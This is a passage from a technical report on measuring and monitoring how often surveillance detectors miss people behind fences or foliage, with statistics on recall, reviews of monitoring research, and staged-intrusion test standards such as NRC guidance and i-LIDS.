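| None | 0.95 | 50 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 125 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 425 |
| All | 0.20 | 800 |

The detector is the same in every row. A test with randomly chosen approaches gives the first row, however large the test is.

The average is also a poor guide to which improvement to make. Raising the 19 good conditions from 0.99 to 1.00 lifts the average to 0.96 but doesn't help against an informed intruder. Improving the weak condition from 0.20 to 0.60 halves that intruder's chance of getting through, yet it lifts the average only slightly more, to 0.97.

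The lowest recall in a test can also mislead, because small samples can produce bad results by chance. If all 20 conditions had a true recall of 0.90 and testers tried each one ten times, there would be a 77% chance that at least one scored 0.70 or lower. A condition with unusually low recall therefore needs more trials before testers call it a blind spot.

### Do intruders know where the weak condition is?

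One could reasonably object that the worst case rarely happens. Most trespassers have never thought about the detector's training data, and someone who crosses a border once gets no chance to experiment. The average may be a fair estimate for them.

As far as the published account shows, the Marines had no access to the model's internals, yet within a day they found several ways to evade detection. But they were trained soldiers and faced no consequences for failing. If the same Marines had supplied the training data, which is unclear from the account, they had also spent six days seeing what the system learned from. So the test is good evidence about people who can watch a system at work, such as employees or neighbors, and weaker evidence about strangers.

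People who don't know the system's weaknesses can still benefit from them by repeating what worked. In the example with 20 conditions, a random approach succeeds about 5% of the time, but 81% of those successes happen in the weak condition. Someone who got through once by luck and repeats the same approach therefore has a 65% chance of getting through again, even without understanding why it worked. A smuggling group whose members compare notes would come to favor the weak condition in the same way.

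Some intruders will also find these gaps without learning about them, because people hiding from guards tend to keep to foliage and shadow, where detectors also do badly.

An operator who mainly expects stray hikers can plan around roughly the average recall. If the operator expects organized or repeated attempts, they should plan around the lowest recall found so far and assume that some conditions would lower it further. Probably nobody would have included a cardboard box in a list of 20 test conditions, which is a good reason to have people try to get past the system before it goes into service.

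## Can the system tell that it may be missing something?

An operator could work around a blind spot if the system warned them whenever it was likely to miss someone. The confidence scores in its output can't provide this warning, because the system reports a score only for each box it draws around a detected object, and a missed person has no box.

Ordinary detectors don't estimate the chance that an area without boxes is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) derived such an estimate from the objectness scores of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and CenterNet, and reported a calibration error of 0.99. Calibration error is the average gap between the estimated probability and the actual frequency, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

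Their own network predicts a density $\lambda$ of object centers at every pixel. Adding up the density over a region $A$ gives the number of objects expected there, and the probability that the region contains no object center is

$$P(A \text{ is empty}) = \exp\left(-\int_A \lambda(x)\,dx\right).$$

If the network's expected count for a patch of scrub is 0.2 people, the chance that the patch is empty is $e^{-0.2}$, or 82%. On street scenes, the calibration error of these probabilities stayed below 0.02. On drone pictures, it was between 0.08 and 0.23 for the harder question of whether any part of an object overlaps a region. The network learns the density from labeled pictures, much as a detector learns boxes. If it mistakes a person behind mesh for part of the fence, the density there will be low too. The researchers did not test the network with fences or on unfamiliar terrain.

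### Doubt, unfamiliarity and visibility

People use the word "uncertainty" for several signals that a system would have to compute in different ways.

A low confidence score on a bounding box indicates *doubt about a detection*. In *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems* (2022), Henriksson, Berger and Ursing pasted a package over the upper bodies of pedestrians in street pictures. The average confidence of a small YOLO model fell from 0.844 to 0.704, so the score carried some information about the occlusion. But in 8.3% of the frames the detection disappeared, leaving no score to examine.

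*Unfamiliarity* is the distance between a new picture and the training distribution. One way to measure it is to store the network's features for the training pictures and calculate how far the new picture's features lie from the nearest stored ones. This works for a whole scene and doesn't require the detector to have drawn a box around an object.

*Visibility* is the share of the watched area, or of a particular object, that the camera can see. A simulator can calculate it exactly, but a real robot needs a substitute. Schreiber, Ji and colleagues (2023) built one for a robot that drives between rows of crops, described in *An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection*. They labeled a camera image as blocked if it was blurred or its pixels varied little, and corrected these labels by hand. They labeled the lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances,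 as blocked if the median distance over its central 215° was under 0.3 m. They then trained a network to predict both labels.

These labels work for a leaf that brushes against the lens. A mesh fence several meters away leaves the picture sharp and varied, so it would be labeled as a clear view. If the camera is fixed, an operator can use the fence's known bar width and spacing and the viewing angle to calculate how much of the scene is visible, without a neural network. The calculation is harder for foliage because it moves and grows.

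A warning based only on how unfamiliar a scene looks can miss a fence that appears hundreds of times in the training pictures, even if the fence hides almost everything behind it. An unfamiliar but fully visible scene, such as an empty hillside under fresh snow, would not trigger a warning based only on how much of the view is blocked.

### A soup can behind other groceries

Yuanzhi He's study, *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, tests whether a detector's confidence depends on how much of an object is visible. In a robot simulator, the target is a soup can, a milk carton or a can of tomato sauce on a table. Between 3 and 12 other groceries form a wall between it and a fixed camera. The simulator stores the position and shape of every object, so it can count the target's visible pixels without a detector. The target counts as visible if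 at least 40 pixels show, about a fifth of the number that show when nothing blocks the view. Each target appears in 25 random layouts for each number of groceries.

| Groceries in front of the target | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target visible from the fixed camera | 100% | 100% | 67% | 12% |
| Grounding DINO, mean confidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Grounding DINO reports the target | 95% | 97% | 95% | 92% |
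| OWLv2, mean confidence | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| SAM 3, mean confidence | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Target visible from the best of 24 viewpoints | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The confidence of Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, stayed the same while the target went out of view, because the detector put its box on similar groceries nearby. A robot that moved its camera only when the detector's confidence was low would not have moved it in 92% of the scenes with the thickest wall.

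The scores of OWLv2 and SAM 3 did fall, but not reliably enough to serve as a warning. AUROC measures a warning signal by the chance that it scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. The AUROC of low confidence for telling hidden targets from visible ones was 0.76 with OWLv2, 0.50 with Grounding DINO and 0.46 with SAM 3. Even OWLv2, with its threshold set to keep 95% of the visible targets, reported the target in 95% of the scenes with 12 groceries.

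Low confidence is also a poor sign of occlusion. When the groceries stood in a ring around the target, Grounding DINO reported the target in about 40% of scenes, down from 100%, although it stayed visible in all but one. In a test with nine products, the confidence score depended more on the product than on the view. Cream cheese, which was never visible to the fixed camera, averaged about 0.60, while ketchup, visible in 88% of its scenes, averaged 0.39.

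The study repeats the test on 2,898 frames from 40 real video clips in which people have outlined one object. A frame counts as occluded if the object's visible area is under 30% of its median for the clip. Grounding DINO's average confidence fell from 0.73 with the object in full view to 0.53 in occluded frames, so on real video its confidence depended somewhat on visibility. Yet the model reported an object in 99% of the 138 occluded frames, and 94% of those boxes didn't match the outlined object.

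The study attributes this mainly to boxes drawn around other objects of the same kind. That can't be the whole explanation, because in clips with only one such object, the box still matched in just 8% of the occluded frames. The scoring may also contribute, since a match requires an IoU above 0.5 with the visible part, and a box around the object's full outline can fail even when it is in the right place.

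### What a second viewpoint added

With 12 groceries in the way, moving the simulated camera to the best viewpoint raised the share of scenes with a visible target by 88 percentage points. The share in which Grounding DINO reported the target rose by only 8 points, because the detector had already reported it from the fixed view even though it was hidden. A team that relied on those reports would see little reason to buy a movable camera.

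A further test used 40 scenes with a soup can behind five objects of similar size. A program picked the three views in which SAM 3 scored the can's presence highest, and combined them with depth measurements to calculate the can's position. It could locate the can in all 40 scenes, compared with 5% from the fixed view, but the calculated position was within 10 cm of the truth in only 58% of scenes. That margin is larger than the distance of about 5 cm between the target and neighboring groceries in the main experiment. The study leaves out the time and energy needed to move the camera.

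These table-top results may not fully apply to a fence line. Grounding DINO kept reporting the can because similar objects stayed in view. Behind a fence at night there is usually no second person for the detector to box by mistake, so if it fails, it will more likely draw no box at all. It could still give false reassurance by boxing a guard or passer-by near an intruder, though an alarm for the wrong person might bring somebody to the right place. Groceries are also solid, so the experiment doesn't cover fragmented occlusion, and a camera on a mast can't choose among 24 viewpoints.

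The test method transfers to other sites better than the numbers do. A colleague can stand at marked points behind the fence at a new site while someone else measures how much of them is visible in the images. Comparing those measurements with the system's confidence scores would show whether the scores track visibility there.

### Scoring unfamiliar objects

*Out-of-distribution detection* means flagging inputs that differ from the training distribution. Many methods start from the network's raw score $f_i$ for each class $i$, before it turns these scores into probabilities. A common choice is the energy score,

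$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and a higher value means less evidence for any of them. Suppose the classes are person, car and animal. A clear pedestrian gets raw scores of 6, 1 and 0, which give a confidence of 0.99 for "person" and an energy of −6.0. An odd shape gets 2, −3 and −3. Its confidence is also 0.99, because confidence only compares the classes with one another, but its energy is −2.0. A system that flags everything above −4 would catch the odd shape.

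Such a score can't help if the system applies it only to boxes the detector has already produced. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, criticize most existing methods for this limitation. They used an image generator to paint unusual objects into street pictures and trained detectors to report them as an extra class, "unfamiliar".

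On a test set with 557 unfamiliar obstacles on roads, the new detector found 474. An older method that scores existing boxes found 16, and an ordinary detector found 142, even when a box with any label counted as a detection. The new detector also drew 471 false boxes, about one for every obstacle it found. On pictures from the web, with unusual viewpoints and crowded groups such as flocks of sheep, it found 57% of the unfamiliar objects. The ordinary detector found 61%, but with more than five times as many false boxes.

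The best recent lidar results come from *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), which adjusted the energy score because a few classes, such as road and building, supply most of the laser points. Average precision for individual points reached 61%, more than ten times the previous best. But when the points were grouped into objects, the system found only about 26% of the unfamiliar ones. A much simpler score had found the same share, so the gain for objects came from fewer false alarms.

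The lidar test used objects that the network had no class for, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. But a patrol needs to detect when it may have missed a person behind a mesh. The detector already has a class for people, and the mesh may be familiar as well, so there may be nothing unusual for these methods to flag.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that developers should therefore judge a monitor by the errors it catches. In one example, brightening a set of small pictures lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened pictures would discard four correct answers for every error it caught, and would miss the errors on ordinary pictures.

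*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining different kinds of monitor. One checks the *operating domain*, the written list of places, conditions and objects for which a system is meant to work. Another checks for unfamiliar input, and a third looks for signs that the model itself is failing. For a patrol, the operating-domain check can be very simple. A clock, a weather station and a map can show that it is dark or foggy, or that the patrol is outside the tested area, and none of them shares the detector's blind spots.

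### Predicting misses while the system runs

Some monitors look directly for missed objects. In *Did You Miss the Sign?*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019) noticed that a detector's internal features were often strongly active at the location of a traffic sign even when the detector missed it. They trained a second network to check strongly active regions where the detector had drawn no box and decide whether each contained a missed sign. At a setting that caught 80% of the missed signs in these regions, 90% of its alarms were correct, compared with 76.5% in simulated fog. It performed equally well on German signs after training on Belgian ones.

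Lowering the detector's threshold would have been a poor substitute, because simulated fog raised the miss rate from 25% to 60%, and bringing it back down meant accepting every candidate box. But the 80% figure appears to count only missed signs that the detector's features reacted to. If the visible parts of a person behind a fence don't produce a strong reaction in those features, this kind of monitor has nothing to examine.

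Newer monitors assess the whole frame. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, trained a small network to predict from a camera detector's features whether a frame contains at least one missed object. Its AUROC on two driving datasets ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, depending on the detector and dataset. A monitor trained only on the detector's confidence scores reached 0.70 to 0.85, so those scores are fairly useful when the images resemble the monitor's training data. The new monitor failed to flag 3% to 21% of frames with missed objects. In the 3% case, the published results imply that about three in ten of its warnings were false.

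Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested a similar idea on lidar from a car. Features from four frames spread over 1.5 seconds gave an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single frame. Two simpler signals did worse. The distance to familiar frames reached only 0.617, direct evidence that unfamiliarity is a weak guide to misses. The detector's highest confidence score in the frame, with low values taken as a warning, reached 0.436, which is worse than guessing. Frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, so at least one object is more likely to get a high score. On a patrol, a high score for one clearly visible guard could likewise prevent a warning about a missed intruder.

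All of these monitors learn from labeled misses, so each has its own training distribution. The results on German signs are encouraging, but road signs look similar across Europe. The two driving monitors were tested only on the kinds of recordings they were trained on, and a monitor trained on city streets may fail on the same hillside where its detector fails.

### Estimating a fall in accuracy without labels

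An operator may only want to know whether a system is doing worse this month than last. The simplest method, *average confidence*, treats a mean confidence of 0.9 as an accuracy of about 90%. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, show that this tends to overstate accuracy in changed surroundings, because the network stays confident while making more mistakes. They got better estimates on measured radar data by comparing the mix of classes in the outputs with the mix in the training labels. But on a patrol, if the detector suddenly stops reporting people, it could be failing or there could be no one there.

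Methods for cameras have similar aims. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) predicts a detector's mAP over ten frames from its internal features and can raise a warning when the predicted value drops too low. In *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (2025), Yoo, Kwon and colleagues use the overlapping candidate boxes that duplicate removal normally deletes. If many confident candidates agree with the final box, the detection is probably sound. Again, this gives little information about an area where the detector had no good candidates.

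Zang and colleagues point out that unlabeled data and a detector's outputs generally aren't enough to determine its true accuracy without some assumption about how the new conditions differ from the old, so a better formula alone can't remove this limit.

### What the warnings cost

Some warnings about possible misses are false alarms. In the lidar test by Yatbaz and colleagues, about 153 of every 1,000 frames contained a miss. The table converts their results into warnings per 1,000 frames.

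| Share of miss frames caught | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76 | 203 | 27% |
| 80% | 122 | 425 | 22% |
| 90% | 137 | 544 | 20% |
| 95% | 145 | 643 | 18% |

Picking frames at random would be right 15% of the time, so at the strictest setting the monitor adds very little. The researchers recommend it only as a supplement to other evidence.

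Misses are much rarer on a quiet patrol than on a busy road, so a larger share of the warnings would be false. Suppose a system runs the monitor once a minute, or 480 times in an eight-hour shift, and a missed person is in view at one of those checks every ten shifts. If the rates in the first row still held, guards would get about 115 false warnings per shift and one correct warning every 20 shifts, and they would soon ignore all of them.

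When leaves briefly covered the sensors, earlier monitors predicted failures that never happened. Schreiber and colleagues reduced these false alarms with their visibility estimate, which their network uses to decide when to rely on what the robot recorded a moment before. This works for a leaf that the robot passes in a second, but if a hedge runs along the whole route, the robot has no recent clear view to use.

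A warning takes less staff time if it doesn't call a guard. It could make a robot slow down and take another picture, or mark a stretch of the route as unchecked in the log. A fixed fence doesn't need a new warning in every frame. The operator can mark the ground behind it as poorly covered once on the site map and send a guard there on a schedule. The monitor then only has to report changes, such as fog or a hedge that has grown across the view.

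## How can misses be found before deployment?

A monitor running alongside the detector can't be relied on to notice missed people, so testers have to look for blind spots before anyone depends on the system. In each test, they need to know that a person is there without relying on the detector. They can use old pictures that have been labeled, place figures in a simulator, or have a colleague walk along the fence with a radio. Labeled pictures cost almost nothing to reuse and colleagues cost the most, so it makes sense to start with the pictures and use the results to choose where to send people.

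### Separating places and conditions

A held-out location test takes little more work than an ordinary test, because it uses the same labeled pictures and only changes which of them go into training. It shows how far recall drops in new places, but not why, and the average can hide a site with poor recall. If recall is 0.94 at four held-out places and 0.50 at a fifth, the average is still 0.85.

When testing a detector, the number of sites matters more than the number of pictures. If the detector performs badly at one site in ten, a test with ten held-out sites has a 35% chance of including none of the bad ones, however many pictures each site supplies. It takes 29 sites to bring that chance below 5%, and few operators have labeled pictures from that many. Operators with only a few sites can still test on all of them by training the detector several times, each time leaving out a different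 site and testing on it.

Breaking recall down by condition takes slightly more work. Testers add details to each label, such as the person's height in pixels, their posture, the light and what stands in front of them, then calculate recall separately for each condition. This finds weaknesses only in the conditions they thought to record, and a condition with only a dozen labeled people gives a very rough figure.

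### When fence and terrain go into separate tests

Breaking recall down by one condition at a time can hide a problem that appears only when two conditions occur together. The recall figures in this table are invented.

| | In the open | Behind a fence |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar terrain | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| New terrain | 0.85 | 0.45 |

A team that tests fences only at its home site, and new terrain only with people in the open, measures three of these four numbers. It might estimate the fourth by assuming that the two effects are independent. The fence preserves 0.75/0.95, or 79%, of the detections, and the new terrain preserves 0.85/0.95, or 89%. The estimate is then

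$$0.95 \times \frac{0.75}{0.95} \times \frac{0.85}{0.95} \approx 0.67.$$

The team expects the system to miss 33 people in 100 behind a fence on new terrain, and it misses 55.

An ordinary detector can produce a gap like this. Most people in the open at the home site score well above the threshold, so a moderate loss of evidence leaves them above it, but two moderate losses together push many of them below. One way to allow for this is to multiply odds (detections divided by misses) instead of recall. The odds are 19 in the open at home, 3 behind the home fence and 5.67 in the open on new terrain. The estimated odds behind a fence on new terrain are therefore $3 \times 5.67 / 19 \approx 0.89$, which corresponds to a recall of 0.47. A team with only the first three measurements should probably plan around the lower estimate, and it should still measure recall behind a fence on new terrain.

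A large mixed test set can also hide low recall for people who are behind a fence on new terrain. Suppose the test pictures show 1,000 people: 800 in the open on familiar terrain, 100 behind a fence on familiar terrain, 90 in the open on new terrain and 10 behind a fence on new terrain. Recall is 0.45 for the last group, but it is 0.72 for everyone behind a fence, 0.81 for everyone on new terrain and 0.92 overall.

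No published study seems to report results for people with and without a fence in front of them, in both familiar and new terrain. The landmine comparison by Lekhak and colleagues comes fairly close, but its American pictures have both new terrain and more hidden mines, so the two factors change together. Pegoraro and Pflugfelder graded how hidden people were, but only among trees.

### Pasted fences and simulated sites

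If the test data has no pictures of people behind fences on new terrain, testers can get a first estimate of how often the detector will miss them by pasting a fence onto pictures of people in the open on that terrain. They draw bars or mesh of a known width and spacing, match the color and blur to the picture, and run the detector with and without the fence. The person, light and background stay the same, so the fence must have caused any new miss. The labels also stay accurate, which is hard to achieve with real foliage.

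A useful control places the same fence beside the person instead of in front of them. If the detector still misses the person, occlusion can't be the whole explanation, and the fence is probably interfering with detection because it is unfamiliar scenery.

Fences drawn onto test images leave out effects such as the glare of an infrared lamp on wire and the shadows that bars cast on people behind them. Kassaw and colleagues also found that networks performed better on objects behind artificial occluders than on objects behind real ones. Good results with drawn fences are therefore weak evidence that a system will work at a real fence, though poor results are a reason to check there.

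Testers can cover more conditions in a simulator than by walking the site. They build a three-dimensional model of the site, put figures in it and render the view from the camera's position. They can then change the height of the sun or the angle at which the camera views the fence, and the simulator records exactly how much of each figure is visible. Six viewing angles, five distances, four kinds of light, four postures and three fences make 1,440 combinations. Walking through each one once at the real site would take 240 hours, at ten minutes each.

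The main weakness of simulation is that rendered images differ from the photographs the detector was trained on, so the detector may miss a figure because the grass looks artificial. Testers can check for this by rendering some scenes that they have also photographed and comparing the detector's recall on the two sets. If recall is similar, the simulated trends across angles and distances are probably sound.

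Simulated recall figures are less trustworthy than the trends they show. A simulator also contains only what someone has modeled, so it can leave out cases nobody thought of, such as a fence with bindweed growing through it.

### Searching for groups of failures

Automated search can find previously unidentified conditions in which the detector misses people. A program takes every labeled person in the test pictures, including those the detector missed, and describes each one by the features that a network computes from that part of the picture. It groups people with similar features and ranks the groups by recall. A reviewer then looks at the groups with the lowest recall and tries to work out what the pictures share, for example "crouching, seen from above, behind mesh". A large general-purpose network probably provides better features than the detector itself, which may have lost the details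 that set a group apart.

In a simulator, a program can search for misses by changing the angle, light or posture a little at a time and keeping the changes that lower the detector's score, until the detector no longer detects the figure. This is usually much faster than rendering every combination, though the program may end up with a scene that could never occur.

Some of the worst groups will have high measured miss rates only by chance, and this is more likely when testers sort people into many groups. With 200 groups of 60 people and a true miss rate of 8% in each, there is a 78% chance that at least one group will have a measured miss rate of 18% or more, so testers should check a suspicious group on new pictures. The search also can't find a person the labelers overlooked or a condition that appears in none of the pictures. Coverage measures are needed to find missing conditions.

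### How many staged walks are enough?

In a staged walk, a colleague crosses the real site while the system runs as it would in service. This tests the camera, the video link, the threshold and the alarm rule together, but only at that site and in that day's conditions.

The calculation that capped recall in the Squad X game works here too, with misses and detections swapped. After $n$ independent walks without a miss, the 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

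$$m_{95} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Walks without a miss | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A system that detects all 30 walkers in a test may still miss nearly one walker in ten. In longer tests with no misses, the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate is about $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of walks, so lowering that limit tenfold takes about ten times as many walks.

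Finding a large gap takes far fewer test walks than ruling out a small one. In the invented example, five walks behind the fence on new terrain would produce at least one miss 98% of the time. Measuring recall there takes more walks. If the system detects 18 walkers out of 40, the 95% range for its true recall runs from about 0.31 to 0.60. A sensible plan is to make a few walks under each of many conditions, then many walks under the conditions where detection looks weak or matters most.

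### Why a long video is not thousands of trials

Neighboring video frames share the same person, light and fence, so they are not independent tests of a detector. Thirty walks of ten seconds each, filmed at 30 frames a second, produce 9,000 frames. If the detector found the person in all of them, treating the frames as independent would wrongly put the upper limit on the miss rate at 0.03%.

The correlation $\rho$ between results from the same walk measures how much they repeat each other. It is 0 if the frames are independent and 1 if every frame gives the same result. A walk of $k$ frames is then worth about

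$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent frames. With 300 frames and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1 it is fewer than ten. And if the question is whether the next intruder will set off an alarm, the unit to count is the walk, which leaves 30 trials and a limit of 9.5%.

The results of different walks can also share causes. If one colleague in an orange vest makes all 30 walks on the same afternoon, the limit applies only to that colleague, in that vest and that afternoon's light. Varying the people, clothes and days makes the same number of walks more useful.

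### Walking, crawling and rolling at nuclear sites

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (1997) gives detailed guidance on staged intrusions and sets a design goal of 90% detection with 95% confidence. Testers choose the most vulnerable spot in each segment of the perimeter and work out which approach is most likely to succeed there. They then make 30 attempts, divided equally among the approaches that apply, with any left over going to the hardest one. They test the segments in random order so that a segment doesn't look weak only because they always tested it in the afternoon.

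The guide defines the movements closely enough for another team to repeat them:

| Movement | Approximate speed | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 5 m per second | Upright |
| Walking | 1.5 m per second | Upright, normal stride |
| Crawling | 0.03 m per second | Prone, body at right angles to the detection zone |
| Rolling | 0.03 m per second | Low, body parallel to the detection zone |

At the crawling speed, a person takes about four minutes to cross a strip 6 m wide. The system should detect anyone who weighs at least 35 kg.

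If the system misses an attempt and the testers find no fault in it, they can make ten more and accept 39 detections out of 40. The guide also accepts 48 out of 50. Passing at 40 or 50 attempts gives less than the stated confidence. A system with a true recall of exactly 90% would detect 30 out of 30 only 4% of the time, but at least 39 out of 40 about 8% of the time and at least 48 out of 50 about 11% of the time. If testers use all three chances in turn, it would pass about 14% of the time. Yet a better system, with a true recall of 95%, would still fail the full procedure about 43% of the time.

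NRC also accepts a slower alternative in which testers make one difficult attempt on each segment every week. Fifty detections in a year can replace the separate performance test, and three misses restart the count. This probably suits cameras better, because a year of attempts includes low sun, snow, and hedges with and without leaves.

The 1997 guide's numbers are easier to apply to cameras than its assumptions about the site. The guide mainly covers microwave links, buried cables, infrared beams and tensioned wires, with cameras used to check what caused an alarm. It also describes a strip beside the barrier that is clear of anything that could hide a person, which a patrol robot in scrubland doesn't have.

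The guidance is overdue for replacement. NRC's *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* (2020) found it technically out of date and without provision for new technologies that need different tests. A draft revision, NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (2023), kept the 30-attempt procedure, but in September 2026 the 1997 revision was still the latest issued version on the agency's list, *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*. The draft also cites work from Sandia National Laboratories that divides physical protection into detection, delay and response. That division is a good reason to record the time of each alarm, since an alarm is little use after the intruder has left.

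### What a camera test should add

The closest US nuclear guidance on cameras concerns video motion detection, which raises an alarm when pixels change in a suspicious way. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017) recommends tests in which a person walks and runs at various speeds, crawls extremely slowly, and belly-crawls under cloth of about the same color as the ground. It also advises testing in the lowest-contrast light expected at the site.

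Some of these tests address weaknesses of that technology. Software that adapts to gradual changes in daylight can also adapt to a very slow intruder, and somebody moving toward the camera changes fewer pixels than somebody crossing its view. A learned detector that examines each frame separately has no special difficulty with slow movement, but the prone posture and the cloth still matter because its training images may include neither. For a site with fences, testers should add people who stand still behind the mesh, at several distances and viewing angles.

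The test should also include video compression. Bowen and colleagues warn that compression above 20% starts to remove fine detail, first in the distance. A distant person behind a fence is visible only as fine detail, so testing on uncompressed video could overstate the recall the operator will get.

### Britain's sterile zone tests

Staged walks are expensive to repeat for every product, so the British government filmed a set of intrusions that it could play to many systems. The Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* (i-LIDS, 2011) includes a "sterile zone" scenario, with two camera views of the ground between security fences. People enter it in nine ways, including crawling, log-rolling, dragging the body along the ground and walking with a ladder. The footage also shows rabbits, foxes, bats and shadows through the fence, which could trigger false alarms.

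Developers received one set of recordings for training and another for their own tests, each about 24 hours long. The Home Office kept a third set private for official evaluations. The score counted intrusions rather than individual frames. A system had ten seconds from the start of an intrusion to raise an alarm, and repeated alarms in that time counted only once.

The index to the recordings lists weather, time of day, distance and how the person moves, so a developer could calculate recall for each condition. It does not record how much of the person a fence hides. Suppliers also tuned their systems to each camera view before the evaluation, so the results are weak evidence of performance in unfamiliar places.

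The scoring deserves a closer look. It combined recall $r$ and precision $p$ as

$$F = \frac{(1+\alpha)\,r\,p}{r+\alpha p},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ gives recall more weight. For systems that alert a guard in real time, the sterile zone scenario used $\alpha = 0.65$, which favors precision. A system that misses one intruder in five and never raises a false alarm scores 0.91. One that catches every intruder, but with one alarm in five false, scores only 0.87. For systems that merely trigger a recording, $\alpha$ was 75, and the scores become 0.80 and nearly 1.00. A buyer who cares about misses should therefore ask for the recall itself.

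The Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) user guide* page says that distribution of the recordings ended in November 2014, though the testing organization BRE continued sterile zone evaluations. BRE's *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme* reports that the program has since shut down and that a consultation on its replacement was planned to last until April 2025.

### Current standards

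The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026), an international standard published in February 2026, covers performance tests and grades for software that analyzes video in real time. It includes the i-LIDS sterile zone scenario as an example, along with tests outside sterile zones. Its degrees of difficulty account for extreme weather, camera shake and how much the target is obscured, a clear improvement on an index with no entry for occlusion. A buyer should still ask whether the supplier had tuned the system to the test site and what obscured the target, because a result with a solid panel may not hold for a mesh.

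The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a sensor or algorithm performs too poorly even though nothing has broken, such as when a car fails to detect a pedestrian. It requires developers to examine known hazardous situations and look for unknown ones. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses AI in road vehicles more specifically. Neither standard specifies what share of objects a patrol system must detect, but looking for unknown hazards is just as necessary for patrol systems as for cars.

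### People who try to get past the system

A fixed list of movements can't include every trick. NRC notes that the rules for power reactors assume "determined and knowledgeable" adversaries, and the Marines in the Squad X test found several ways past a prototype within a day. Operators can set up the same kind of test by letting a few people watch the system at work, showing them the results of earlier tests, and rewarding anyone who reaches a marked point without setting off an alarm. A separate camera should film each attempt, and someone should walk the same route without the trick for comparison.

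Having testers try to get past the system undetected is the best way to find conditions that nobody listed, but it can't measure how often the system misses ordinary trespassers. If testers get through in 5 of 20 attempts, that 25% rate doesn't apply to people who wander in, because the testers chose the attempts most likely to work. If testers fail all day, they may only have run out of time or ideas.

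Testers' record of getting past the system gives a rough idea of how much remains to find. Suppose they succeed 12 times using seven different tricks, four of which appear only once. A standard statistical estimate puts the chance that the next success involves a new trick at about 4 in 12. The estimate assumes that each success is independent of the others, so it can be far off if testers copy one another.

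Each success can then become a staged walk that others repeat after the supplier changes the system. The repeat should vary the trick. If the supplier has added pictures of a particular cardboard box to the training set, a second test with that box shows only that the detector has learned the box. A wheeled trash bin would be a better test.

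## How can one measure what the training data do not cover?

A coverage measure compares a description of the training pictures with a description of the site, and lists what occurs at the site but not in training. A team can make this comparison before it trains a detector or sends anyone to walk along a fence. Unlike a held-out location test, the measure identifies the missing conditions, but it doesn't measure how many people the detector would miss in them.

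### Describing pictures by factors

The description uses *factors*, each with a few possible *values*. The example in this section has four:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Terrain | grass, scree, snow, tarmac |
| Occluder | none, foliage, upright bars, mesh |
| Distance | near, middle, far |
| Light | day, dusk, infrared at night |

Each picture gets one value per factor, such as "snow, mesh, far, dusk". There are 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 full combinations.

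A dataset can have many pictures but contain few of these combinations. A camera fixed above a car park records hundreds of thousands of frames in a shift, and every one shows tarmac. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, found the same problem in aviation. They took 1.97 million rows of simulation data from earlier work on an aircraft collision-avoidance system and divided altitude difference, vertical speed and time to closest approach into small ranges, which gave 192,000 combinations. The data contained only 6,455 of them, or 3.4%, with an average of about 300 rows each. Like most patrol footage, the simulations were not designed to cover every combination.

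### Where the factors come from

Most of the factors can come from the system's written operating domain, which engineers in driving and aviation call the operational design domain. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a standard format that sorts its entries into scenery, environment and dynamic objects. For a patrol, terrain and fences are scenery, light and weather are environment, and people and vehicles are dynamic objects. The entries need clear boundaries. For example, a team can check coverage of "grass, scree or snow on slopes of up to 30 degrees" but not of "rough country".

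The description should also include the camera. In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) plan recordings for trucks and trams. They note that sensors mounted higher than on a car see the scene from a different viewpoint, which may make software trained on data from cars less reliable. They compare the operating domain a team has defined with the one it has recorded, and use the gaps to plan the next recordings. Some gaps are much easier to fill than others. A map shows where to find a narrow junction and a weather service helps with rain, but no such database lists temporary structures, which for a patrol would include the mesh panels around a building site.

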